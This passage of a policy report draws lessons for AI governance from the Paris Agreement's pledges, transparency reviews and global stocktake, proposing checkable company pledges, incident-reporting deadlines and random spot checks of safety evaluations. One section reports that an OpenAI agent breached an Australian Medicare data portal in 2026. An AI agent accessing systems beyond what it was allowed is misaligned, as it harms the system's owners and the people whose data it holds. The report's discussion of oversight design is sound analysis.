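Pledges can still improve somewhat after the founding deal. According to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), governments agreed in 2018 to explain their pledges, and in 2023 they encouraged one another to submit targets covering the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Many countries have moved toward such targets without a binding rule. Requiring a particular kind of pledge has proved much harder than requiring an explanation.

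A strict format in 2015 might have kept some countries out of the Paris Agreement, which was meant to include nearly every country. An AI agreement among a few states or companies could still work if a minor member stayed out over the format, but not if a leading developer did. The safest course is probably to fix the unit and the required information in the founding text and let each party choose how much to promise. Smaller developers could have lighter duties, as in Switzerland's proposal that the poorest countries and small islands apply its rules "to the extent possible". The text should also set a date for revising the format. Decision 4/CMA.1 did this for its own list of information, which governments will begin reviewing in 2027, with a decision due in 2028.

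### What AI companies have promised so far

A pledge that others can check and compare needs seven pieces of information: the *actor* who makes it, the *activity* it covers, the *unit* of measurement, the *baseline* from which to measure change, the *date*, any *exceptions*, and the *evidence* that will show whether the actor kept the pledge. Existing AI commitments include some of these.

Sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, they promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris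 AI summit in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds in its framework beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but could choose what those thresholds were.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments followed in February 2026. The South Centre, a policy institute of developing countries, describes two of them. One is to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that policymakers have better data. The other is to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. Companies are supposed to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework.

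| | Seoul: red-team testing | Seoul: publish a risk framework | New Delhi: multilingual evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 16 named developers | 16 named developers | Participating companies |
| Activity | Testing frontier models | Managing severe risks | Evaluating models across languages and cultures |
| Unit | None | One published document | None |
| Baseline | None | Not needed | None |
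| Date | None | By February 2025 | None |
| Exceptions | Left to the company | Sensitive details | Not specified |
| Evidence | Not specified | The document itself | A voluntary progress report |

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check because anyone can see whether the document exists. After the deadline, a civil-society tracker graded the sixteen companies and found that only six had fully met the commitments. But this promise resembles the duty to submit an NDC. A company can publish on time and still set its thresholds so high that they never affect a decision.

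The promised work on multilingual evaluation is useful to many countries, but a company could claim to have kept the promise after testing one model in one more language. Two companies could also report "progress" without anyone knowing which had done more.

Governments promised even less in New Delhi. Their declaration, which 86 countries had signed when Dawn reported on it, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but contained no concrete commitments to regulate it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, was milder, and thought the most important thing was to have any commitments at all. His view is reasonable for a first round, provided the parties make the next one more specific. Without a unit or a baseline, they could not show that a second pledge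 went further than the first.

### Making a vague promise checkable

A company might pledge, "We will test our frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release." The company would still decide which models count as frontier, what counts as a test and when a release has happened. It could keep its promise by running a short test the evening before the launch. The version of the pledge below fills in the form with invented numbers.

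| Field | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Actor | Company X, including its subsidiaries |
| Activity | Outside testing of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or that beats the company's previous best model on a named set of tests |
| Unit | Working days of full access for an independent tester |
| Baseline | 5 days, the average for the company's models in 2026 |
| Date | At least 20 days for every model completed after 1 March 2027, before any staff outside the testing team use it |
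| Exceptions | Urgent security repairs to a model already tested, reported to the tester within three days |
| Evidence | A statement by the tester of the dates and the access it received, published within 30 days |

An outsider can now find a breach without judging the company's intentions. If the tester had only 12 days, the company broke its pledge. A competitor that promises 10 days has promised half as much, and a later pledge of 25 days would go further than this one. The pledge includes the second condition under "activity" because a threshold in FLOP alone would go out of date.

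The pledge still doesn't commit the company to any action if the tester finds something dangerous. That requires a separate promise, such as restricting the model to the testing team until a repeat test shows the problem is gone. Some details may have to stay secret, since a full list of test questions could help people misuse a model or help a developer train it to pass. The tester can confirm confidentially that it used the agreed questions.

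**Denominators.** AI pledges can have the same weakness as the GDP target. Suppose a company recorded 100 serious incidents last year and promises to halve its incidents per million tasks. If its models then perform three times as many tasks, it can keep the promise with 150 incidents. Customers can use the rate to judge how risky one task is, but the public also needs the total. A pledge to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety has a similar problem, because the company can reach the share by cutting its other research or relabeling some of it as safety work. A party that pledges a ratio should also publish the numerator and denominator.

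**Scope.** A promise that takes effect at public release does not cover anything that happens earlier. A company could use an untested model for months to write code or design its successor, and thieves could steal the weights during that time. Outsiders can see a release much more easily than internal use, so a promise limited to releases is tempting for both sides. The checkable version avoids this problem by taking effect when staff outside the testing team first use the model.

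### Effort and result

A party can promise to do something or to achieve something. The International Court of Justice similarly distinguished the duty to pursue climate measures from obligations of result. A promise to give testers 20 days or to build wind farms is a pledge of effort. A promise to emit no more than 8 Gt, or to keep a model from giving useful help with a biological weapon, is a pledge of result.

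Anthropic provided a recent example of the difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. As a pledge of effort, the announcement does fairly well on the form, because it gives a named actor, an activity, a unit and a date. The baseline is harder to verify, because outsiders cannot easily know when training would otherwise have started. Amodei also said that smaller-scale research would continue, which is an important exception.

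In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The difference between the two is probably due in part to research that continues during the delay, and a pause by one company does not slow its competitors.

Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work on these could still reduce the danger from the model, even if it arrives almost as early. But anyone who measured the pledge by its length would greatly overestimate how much time it gives everyone else. A reviewer would have to ask what the company did with the six weeks and whether the model's defenses improved.

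Pledges of result are closer to what the public cares about, but they are harder to write. The outcome may depend on things outside the party's control, such as economic growth or a new method of attack. Many AI risks also have no accepted measure, so a developer that promised a "safe" model could always find a test to support its claim. Pledges of effort are easier to keep and check, but a party can fulfil them without reducing the risk.

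A designer can ask for both by having each party promise a specific effort, say in advance what it expects the effort to achieve, and state how it will measure the result. The company in the example could promise 20 days of outside testing and state that it expects testers to get past its safeguards half as often as with its previous model. If testers got the 20 days and succeeded just as often as before, the company would have kept its pledge of effort, and reviewers would know that the next pledge should contain something other than more days.

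## Reporting and checking what was done

Even a precise pledge is of little use unless someone reports what the party did and someone else can check the report. The Paris Agreement now has a working system for this. By November 2026 about seven in ten Parties had submitted a first biennial transparency report (BTR), and experts had reviewed most of them. The reviewers can correct a country's data but may not criticize its policies. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Hiroshima reporting framework. About two dozen organizations answered its questions in the first round, and nobody verified the answers.

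### How a country reports and who checks

A BTR starts with an inventory of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Governments calculate most emissions rather than measuring them. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as burning coal, by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. A country that burned 10 million tonnes of coal, at 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, would record 24 million tonnes of CO2. Guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change set out common methods for each sector. The simplest methods use standard factors, and the more demanding ones use factors that researchers have worked out for the country.

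Each party's inventory must also include a consistent annual series going back to 1990, according to UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), a synthesis of the first reports. Without consistency, a country could apply a lower emission factor only to recent years and appear to have cut its emissions.

Parties enter these figures in common tables and use further tables to report progress toward their NDCs and financial and technical support. An analyst can then compare the same line across a hundred countries without searching through each national report.

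Each Party chooses its own indicators to track its NDC. A country whose emissions target is tied to GDP might report its emissions per unit of GDP, and one that promised new forests might report hectares planted. The reporting tables have a common layout, but the pledges differ so much in form that the numbers often can't be compared between countries.

A good indicator can also mislead. Suppose a country promised to cut its emissions from 100 units in 2005 to 60 in 2030, and reports 85 for 2022. It has made 38 percent of the promised cuts (15 of 40 units) in 68 percent of the time. The country can truthfully report progress even though it is far behind a steady path to its target.

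A team of technical experts then reviews the report. According to Transparency Partnership's *Technical Expert Review* (2026), the team examines the inventory, the information on progress and any support the country gave to others. It checks whether these follow the reporting rules and identifies areas for improvement. Some teams visit the country, while others work from documents. The country is supposed to use the team's findings in its next report, according to IIED's *Reviewing climate action*.

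In the last step, the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", governments question each other in workshops at the UN climate talks. Each country presents its policies, progress and difficulties, and the others respond. At the June 2026 session, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Sweden and the UK were among those that had to answer questions about their 2030 targets (Cogswell, 2026, *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable*). The UK had to explain how it would deliver the cuts it still needed.

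### What reviewers may not say

Expert reviewers can tell a government that its inventory omits a refrigerant gas, but not that a promised cut of 5 percent is too small or that its policies are too weak. The GHG Institute, which has proposed reforms to the process, compares the experts to compliance inspectors, although most inspectors are allowed to judge whether what they inspected is good enough.

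Governments had reasons not to let experts grade pledges. Experts who did so would gain some influence over national targets, and a government that expected a bad grade would have a motive to report less. In peer questioning, governments can go a little further and ask each other how they intend to reach their targets. But Cogswell describes the questions as non-confrontational, and nobody has to rule on the answers.

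Developing countries that lack capacity may report less. Their inventories can cover just the reference year of their NDC and the years from 2020 onwards, and they can limit their emissions projections. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Of the 66 developing countries in the 2025 synthesis, 47 used at least one of these provisions. Each country decides whether it needs the flexibility, and the reviewers may not challenge that decision.

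This flexibility kept many countries in the system but left the data incomplete. So few Parties reported emissions for 1990 that the UN secretariat used 2005 as its starting year, and even then it could compare only 81 of the 105 Parties with inventories. Only 30 Parties supplied projections, and they produced less than a third of global emissions. The missing projections are the most serious gap, because a projection can reveal that a country is about to miss its target before the miss appears in an inventory.

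### The first round of reports

The first biennial transparency reports (BTRs) were due on 31 December 2024. By mid-April 2025 the secretariat had received 101, from Parties with about 75 percent of global emissions. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a COP31 draft dated 19 November, counted 140 reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 Parties that had gone through peer questioning.

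UN climate chief Stiell (2026) confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* that governments did not adopt the draft. Other sources support the draft's count of reports. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October assessment from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, found that 138 Parties had reported. The draft's figure for peer questioning is harder to reconcile, because Cogswell put the number at "nearly 50" two weeks before the draft. A session during the conference probably explains the difference. One session in Germany had dealt with 37 countries, according to Holder's *UNFCCC* in BusinessGreen.

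About 55 Parties had still not reported almost two years after the deadline. Many of them were probably least developed countries and small island states, which could report at their discretion. Only 27 of the more than 70 countries in these two groups had reported by June 2026. They emit little, so their missing reports hardly affect the global total. But in April 2025, the countries that had not reported accounted for a quarter of global emissions, so some larger emitters were late as well.

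The secretariat found that 50 of the 79 Parties it assessed had made some progress toward their targets. It warned that several might need to speed up to reach their 2025 or 2030 targets. The 81 Parties with comparable inventories emitted 15.6 percent more in 2021 than in 2005, not counting land use. They had adopted or planned many policies, but population and economic growth outweighed the effect of these policies.

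All of these data stop at 2022, so they were about two years old when the reports arrived. In November 2026 those reports were still the latest that most countries had submitted. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. The secretariat published a new synthesis of the first reports in October 2026, along with its analyses of NDCs and adaptation plans. The three documents indicated that progress toward national targets was "substantially insufficient", according to Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026).

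Expert reviews started slowly and then sped up. Reviewers had completed about 50 by January 2026 and had scheduled more than 30 others for the first half of the year, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. The Maryland assessment calls the reviews constructive. Problems also came up that review teams might have handled inconsistently, so the lead reviewers agreed on common guidance for seven of these problems, according to UNFCCC's *Review Guidance* (2026).

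### Better administration, but little sign of better policy

The clearest benefit of reporting so far has been inside governments. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) draws on reports from 91 developing countries and ten submissions from governments and negotiating groups. More than 20 Parties said reporting had strengthened their climate administration, for example by improving coordination between ministries and tracking of their NDCs. To write a BTR, a government has to find out which ministry holds which data and what is missing.

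Reporting is also a heavy burden. More than 20 Parties depended on a few trained experts, and more than 20 relied heavily on foreign consultants for tasks such as compiling inventories and projecting emissions. Much of that skill can be lost when a consultant leaves or a grant ends. Grants often arrive late and pay for only one report, which makes it hard to keep a team together for the next. Small island states complained that the reporting tools suit larger emitters. Many countries also found that the inventory software and the UN's tools use different names for the same categories.

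One group of Parties said progress was hard to measure because its members had used different methods or baselines for their NDCs than for their inventories. An AI agreement could avoid this by having each party use the same definitions in its pledge and first report.

The governments that gave these accounts were also asking for more money, so they had some reason to emphasize both their achievements and their difficulties. But the details are specific enough to be credible.

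There is much less evidence that the reports change policy. Parties listed almost 5,000 policies and measures in their first BTRs, but we can't tell from that number how many they would have adopted anyway. One government said it would use its expert review to improve its tracking and projections, which would improve its next report but not in itself cut emissions. This fits what Raiser and colleagues found for reviews under other treaties.

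One likely reason, according to the Maryland assessment, is that governments and civil society have paid far less attention to the public stage of the review than its designers envisioned. This is a bigger problem than gaps in the data, because the reports can have little effect unless people use them to press governments. It is too early to conclude that people never will, since no country has yet had to explain a second report that was worse than its first.

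### What AI organizations report

The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023. Its 39 questions are divided into seven sections, which cover risk identification, risk management and security, public reporting, internal governance and incidents, labeling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Organizations choose how much to write. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages annual updates.

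The first 19 reports appeared in May 2025. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organizations that submitted them, along with several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school. Amazon and Meta are not on that list. Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), which the OECD published in September, describes the practices reported in 20 submissions. By late November there were 24 submissions. Only organizations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, could take part. This excluded Chinese developers, who make some of the most capable models.

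The fullest assessment comes from Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published by the Brookings Institution in January. They read all 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They concluded that flexibility had brought in many kinds of organizations but made their reports hard to compare:

- Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages.
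- Thirteen organizations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused mainly on models.
- Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of other companies' models. The rest took mixed or other approaches.
- A third relied extensively on links to other documents, which the organization can later change or delete.

Some of these differences came from the questions themselves. Companies told the OECD that they had not known whether to write about the whole organization or a specific system. Many questions also ask whether an organization does something, without asking how. Companies could answer a question about privacy, for example, by writing that they had a privacy policy.

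The answers were hard to verify too. Most organizations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were testing or planning. They described their red-teaming programs but seldom gave error rates or test results. Developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to their own publications, although they had the staff to give more.

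Bogen and colleagues did find that preparing a report helped some companies clarify who was responsible for what and notice gaps in their policies, much as BTRs have helped governments. Business customers can also use the reports when choosing a supplier. The survey did not use a representative sample, so it doesn't show how common these benefits are.

Companies have mixed feelings about having their reports compared. A company with strong safety practices gains little if readers can't distinguish it from a weaker competitor, which may prefer that they can't. Participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Some governments made similar objections to comparing NDCs.

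The OECD has since released a second version, which *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes as a way to bring in more organizations that use or supply AI systems, as well as those that develop them. Organizations can report at any time, but the next analysis will include only submissions received by 1 September 2026. Wider participation was already the strength of the first version. Bogen and colleagues recommended clearer guidance on which questions apply to whom, more structured questions and some quantitative measures. Without these changes, a larger and more varied set of reports will be even harder to compare.

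| | Paris transparency framework | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | States and the EU | Companies and other organizations |
| Duty to report | Binding, with discretion for the poorest countries and small islands | None |
| Timing | Every two years | Any time, with annual updates encouraged |
| Measurement | Common methods for emissions | Mostly descriptions |
| Outside check | Expert review, then questions from other governments | None |
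| Verdict on adequacy | Not allowed | None |

The Hiroshima framework does not require governments to report anything. A state that promised to supervise its AI developers would therefore need a separate report, which could list the developers it supervises, the tests it required and the incidents it learned about. Companies could report to their national regulator and governments to each other, just as governments collect data from power companies for their biennial transparency reports under the Paris Agreement.

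### What AI reporting would need

An AI agreement could keep the sequence of steps used for climate reports, but it would have to change several of them.

An AI agreement has to define an incident, an evaluation, a release and a covered model before anyone reports on them. Otherwise, one company might count every blocked attempt to misuse its model as an incident and report 400, while another counts only cases of actual harm and reports 3. The more careful company could then look more dangerous. A missing definition can cause trouble for a long time, as in climate reporting, where countries still report climate finance without a standard definition of it. The reporting table should also have separate columns for measures that are in use, on trial or planned.

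The agreement also needs someone other than the reporting company to control the list of covered models. In the Hiroshima framework, each organization chooses what to write about, so it can describe its best-tested product and omit an experimental model that its engineers use every day. A regulator or an international secretariat could keep the list. Developers would declare every model that meets the agreed criteria, including models they use only internally. The regulator would compare their declarations with records from cloud providers and chip sellers, so a developer would need other companies' help to hide a large model.

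Smaller developers could be required to answer fewer questions. Bogen and colleagues suggest a lighter version of the framework for organizations with limited capacity. But the Paris agreement can make exceptions for small countries because their emissions are small, whereas a small company could build or modify a dangerous model. Any exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do rather than how many people the company employs.

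Reviewers need access that cannot be withdrawn in the middle of a review. They should be able to read the original test records, repeat some tests and question staff in private, and they should have a duty to keep commercial and security secrets. Confidentiality is a milder problem in climate reporting, where some governments struggle to get emissions data that companies consider commercially sensitive. A company that chooses and pays its own reviewer can also replace one who is too critical, so the regulator should appoint reviewers and pay them from a levy on all developers.

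The agreement should give these reviewers more freedom than climate experts have. They should at least be able to conclude that a company ran a test as described, that it did not, or that the evidence is insufficient. They could also state whether the test supports the company's safety claim. Some developers might refuse to join on these terms. If so, a review limited to the facts would still be better than unchecked answers.

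Finally, each report needs a short public summary in a fixed format. It should list the models covered, the tests done, the number of incidents by severity, and the reviewer's access and findings. Few people will read 60 pages with dozens of links. A journalist or a customer could compare two-page summaries, and outside groups could use them to rate the companies.

### Why incidents need a deadline

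In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

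Under a system of annual reports, OpenAI could have disclosed the breach as late as 2027 and still been on time. Periodic reports suit emissions because emissions do their damage slowly. After a breach, a government may have to close the weakness, find out what data the intruder saw and warn other agencies with similar systems, and it can't do any of this until it knows about the breach.

An agreement could therefore set several deadlines, which become longer as the required detail increases. The ones below are only an illustration.

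| Time after discovery | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Which system is affected and whether the incident is continuing | The system's owner and its government |
| 15 days | The model involved, the probable cause and the steps taken so far | The developer's regulator and the reviewers |
| 90 days | A full analysis | The reviewers, with a summary for the public |

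The first notice has to go to the country where the damage occurred, which may not be the one that regulates the developer. It should also be short, because a company that must explain the cause within a day will either guess at the cause or delay the notice.

A deadline that starts at discovery favors companies that rarely examine their agents' activity, because they will discover little and have little to report. Each report should therefore give the dates of both the incident and its discovery. If one developer usually finds incidents within two days and another takes two months, reviewers should ask the slower one how it monitors its systems.

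### How much a spot check can find

Reviewers will not have time to examine everything, but they can check a random sample. Suppose a company reports 20 evaluations and did not carry out 2 of them as described. A reviewer picks 5 at random and examines each closely enough to recognize a false description. The chance that one of the two false reports is among the 15 left unchecked is 15/20. If it is, the chance that the other one is there too is 14/19. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

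1 − (15/20 × 14/19) = 0.45

If the reviewer checks 10, the probability is 1 − (10/20 × 9/19), or 0.76. In general, if *d* of *N* reports are false and the reviewer checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The table gives the results for 20 reported evaluations.

| False reports | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 15 |
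|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 4 | 72% | 96% | over 99% |

A small sample is likely to catch widespread false reporting but likely to miss a single false report. Repeating the check makes detection more likely. If the company files 2 false reports out of 20 every year and the reviewer checks 5 each time, the chance of finding at least one rises from 45 percent in the first year to 83 percent over three years. A company that expects to be in the system for a long time therefore takes a considerable risk by filing false reports, even if each year's check is light.

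These figures depend on two conditions. The reviewer must choose the sample after the company has filed its report, since otherwise the company could do those 5 evaluations properly and neglect the rest. The reviewer must also be able to recognize a false report. If the reviewer misses one in five of the false reports examined, the 45 percent falls to 37 percent, which is another reason to give the reviewer the original records.

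If the company also has a model that it never declared or tested, the reviewer won't find it even by checking all 20 reported evaluations, because none of them covers that model. A company with something serious to hide would therefore do better to omit the model than to lie about its tests. To find the omission, reviewers need information from outside the report, for example from a cloud provider's record of a large training run that matches no declared model, or from an employee who can safely tell them about the model.

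## Taking stock and raising the pledges

After parties report, someone has to work out what their efforts add up to, and the parties then have to respond by promising more. Under the Paris Agreement, governments assess their collective progress through the global stocktake. They finished the first stocktake in 2023, and nearly all the new NDCs mention it, but there is little sign that it made them much stronger. Several international bodies could contribute to a similar exercise for AI, but none of them yet compares what governments and companies promised with what they did.

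### The first global stocktake

A stocktake has three parts, which UNFCCC documents call information collection and preparation, technical assessment, and consideration of outputs. The first two overlapped. Governments and experts discussed national reports and scientific evidence in three "technical dialogues" while the secretariat was still gathering the material, according to C2ES's *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) completed its Sixth Assessment Report in stages between 2021 and 2023, in time for the stocktake. After the dialogues, their co-facilitators wrote a synthesis report.

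The political phase ended at the COP28 conference in Dubai, where 29 heads of state and government and 21 ministers spoke at high-level events on 1 and 2 December 2023. The committee in charge published the key messages under its own authority rather than as a consensus, according to the GST High-Level Committee's *First Global Stocktake High-level Committee*. The formal decision did need consensus. *Global stocktake outcome adopted over North-South divide* (Bomzan and Raman, 2023) reports that the conference president declared the decision adopted on the morning of 13 December, a day after the talks should have ended.

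The decision appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2024). Governments agreed that they were "not yet collectively on track", and accepted several uncomfortable numbers:

- The NDCs of the time would cut emissions by 2 percent between 2019 and 2030, or by 5.3 percent with all the conditional parts. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C required 43 percent.
- Policies in place at the end of 2020 would lead to higher emissions than the NDCs implied.
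- People had already used about four-fifths of the carbon budget that gives an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

They also called for the world to triple its renewable energy capacity and double the rate at which energy efficiency improves by 2030. They called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", which no earlier decision in the UN climate talks had mentioned. Governments asked one another to strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2024 where necessary, and encouraged 2035 targets that cover all sectors and greenhouse gases and align with limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

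The Paris Agreement allows the stocktake to assess only collective progress. Governments criticized developed countries as a group for cutting emissions too little by 2020, but they named no country. They also let each government decide how to contribute to the new goals. If renewable capacity only doubles by 2030, the world will miss its goal, but every government will still be able to argue that it did its share.

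### When the new pledges arrived

The next NDCs were due on 10 February 2025, nine months before the COP30 conference in Brazil, to give others time to examine them. Most Parties missed the deadline by a long way.

| Date | Parties with new NDCs |
|---|---|
| 19 June 2025 | 28 |
| 9 September 2025 | 30 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| Early 2026 | 134 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

UNEP's 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* gives a slightly different figure for the end of September because it includes announced targets and leaves out NDCs without a 2035 target. By its count, 60 Parties, with 63 percent of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035. The later rise in the count looks faster than it was because the EU's single NDC counts for 28 Parties.

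The number of pledges submitted more than doubled within three weeks in September 2025, after almost no activity over the summer. That month the UN Secretary-General held an event where leaders could present their pledges, and C2ES had noted beforehand that the deadline seemed to have slipped to the date of the event. Leaders apparently cared more about an audience than about the official deadline. An AI agreement could therefore hold a public meeting on the day pledges are due.

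### Whether the stocktake raised the pledges

According to UNFCCC's *Second annual global stocktake dialogue* (2025), 90 percent of the first 28 Parties to submit reported that the stocktake had informed their NDC. But the rules require Parties to explain how it did so, and a government can comply by adding a paragraph to a pledge it has already written.

The most detailed test is *GST in NDCs*, a study by Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues (2026) for the German Environment Agency. They examined 75 of the NDCs submitted by the end of January 2026, which covered 81 percent of global emissions, including those of the United States. They checked each NDC for responses to 14 paragraphs on cutting emissions in the stocktake decision. They used NotebookLM, an AI tool, to find the relevant passages, then checked the results against the original texts.

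The researchers distinguished NDCs that credited the stocktake from those that covered the same topic without connecting it to the stocktake. For all but the last two calls in the table, they also noted whether the NDCs that credited the stocktake included a target with a number and a date.

| What the stocktake called for | Credit the stocktake | Cover the topic only | Include a target |
|---|---|---|---|
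| More renewables and efficiency | 45 | 30 | 28 |
| Less coal power | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Transition away from fossil fuels | 32 | 17 | 8 |
| Less methane and other non-CO2 gases | 30 | 37 | 15 |
| End to inefficient fossil fuel subsidies | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Protection of forests and ecosystems | 31 | 42 | 20 |
| Stronger 2030 targets | 7 | 10 | n/a |
| Economy-wide targets | 31 | 35 | n/a |

Of the 75 NDCs, 69 mentioned the stocktake and 53 credited at least one of the 14 paragraphs. But the countries that credited none, which include China, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Mexico, produce about 45 percent of the sample's emissions, according to the study's figures. China alone accounts for most of that.

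Mentions of the stocktake are also a poor measure of its influence. Switzerland and the United Kingdom each credited 12 paragraphs, more than anyone else, but the UK told other governments that its 2035 target built on its legislated carbon budget, adopted in 2021, before the stocktake was finished. Zimbabwe's NDC is one of the six in which the researchers found no mention of the stocktake, although the country's representative had described at a UN meeting in June 2025 how the NDC responded to it.

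Beuermann and colleagues do not settle whether the stocktake changed national ambitions or only gave governments new words for existing plans. They conclude that calls with clear numbers had more effect, and recommend more of them in the second stocktake. The evidence for this is mixed. The call to move away from fossil fuels contains no target for any country, yet about as many NDCs credited it as credited the call on forests. Clear numbers may have encouraged governments to set numerical targets, since 28 NDCs included one for renewables or efficiency. But renewables are cheap and popular, so many governments would probably have set such targets anyway.

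The request to strengthen 2030 targets is a better test because it specified a change and a deadline. Only seven NDCs credited the request. Some other governments strengthened their targets without mentioning it, but no G20 member had done so by the time of UNEP's 2025 report. Together with UNEP's finding that the new NDCs barely changed projected warming, this suggests that the first stocktake affected the wording of pledges much more than their strength. The pledges might have been even weaker without the stocktake, though nobody has shown this.

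### The second stocktake and the missing science

Governments launched the second stocktake in Antalya on 18 November 2026 and are due to finish it in 2028. It will be their last chance to use a stocktake to correct course before the 2030 goals fall due.

The next stocktake may have to proceed without the next IPCC assessment. The IPCC publishes its major assessments every five to seven years, while the stocktake happens every five, so their schedules can easily diverge. In 2025, C2ES expected the synthesis report of the seventh assessment in late 2029, after the stocktake. Governments invited the IPCC in 2023 to consider how to align its work with the stocktake, but they disagree about whether it should work faster.

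The EU, small island states and the least developed countries want the IPCC's reports in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *EU Presses for IPCC Reports Before 2028 Global Stocktake* (2026). Saudi Arabia, China and India prefer 2029. Opponents of the faster schedule, who also include Russia, argue that scientists from developing countries would find it harder to take part, according to allAfrica (2026). This concern is reasonable, since an assessment written mainly by scientists from rich countries would carry less weight elsewhere. A delay would also suit any government that wants to avoid new findings in 2028.

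*Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) reports that both sides say they want the stocktake to use the "best available science". Their dispute shows how much can depend on a publication date. An AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by setting a cut-off date and telling reviewers to use whatever evidence exists by then.

### How consensus softens the findings

Decisions in the UN climate talks need consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up any sentence. Suppose each of 194 governments has a 2 percent chance of objecting to a finding, and they decide independently. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98¹⁹⁴, or about 2 percent. With ten governments, it would be about 82 percent. Real governments negotiate in blocs and trade concessions, which makes agreement easier than in this example, but negotiators still have a strong reason to remove anything a single government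 might refuse.

Governments can weaken a sentence without deleting it. The 2023 decision calls for "accelerating efforts towards the phase-down of unabated coal power". A phase-down can stop well short of zero, "unabated" exempts plants that capture their emissions, and a country can accelerate its efforts without closing a plant. Given this wording and the lack of a date, a government could build new coal plants and still claim to have followed the call.

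Governments had similar trouble following up on the stocktake. They set up a dialogue on carrying out its outcomes, then argued over whether it should cover all of them or only finance. Some feared it would become an annual "mini-stocktake". The text they eventually agreed on requires the dialogue to be "facilitative and nonprescriptive", according to Gender Climate Tracker's *Matters related to the global stocktake*. A second dialogue dealt with how the stocktake was influencing NDCs. In a COP30 draft on its results, published by the UNFCCC, the two options for the substantive findings were a placeholder and "No text".

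Consensus rules also let countries block a text they consider too weak. In Antalya, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a political declaration called the "Antalya pact". It lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief. Governments could not agree to repeat the call they had made three years earlier for a transition away from fossil fuels.

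Chatterjee and Kung, whose account is more sympathetic to developing countries, blame the EU for the collapse. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition, and that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its flaws on finance. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported a reference to a fossil fuel roadmap, but Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 that did not. If they are right, a majority vote might have produced a different pact from the one the EU wanted.

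Reforming the process is difficult for the same reason. The items governments failed to agree on in Antalya included how they make decisions. According to C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026), politics is unlikely to help much, because geopolitical tension, tight budgets and the US withdrawal have made consensus harder to reach. Conference hosts have responded by organizing voluntary initiatives outside the negotiations. About 80 countries joined one in Antalya that aims for electricity to supply 35 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035. Such groups can move faster, but the countries that most need to change can stay out.

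An AI agreement could have independent reviewers publish their findings first, so that governments negotiate only their response. The first climate stocktake came close to this, because its co-facilitators published a synthesis before the ministers met. But Parties had to address the negotiated decision in their NDCs, rather than the synthesis.

### What existing AI bodies could supply

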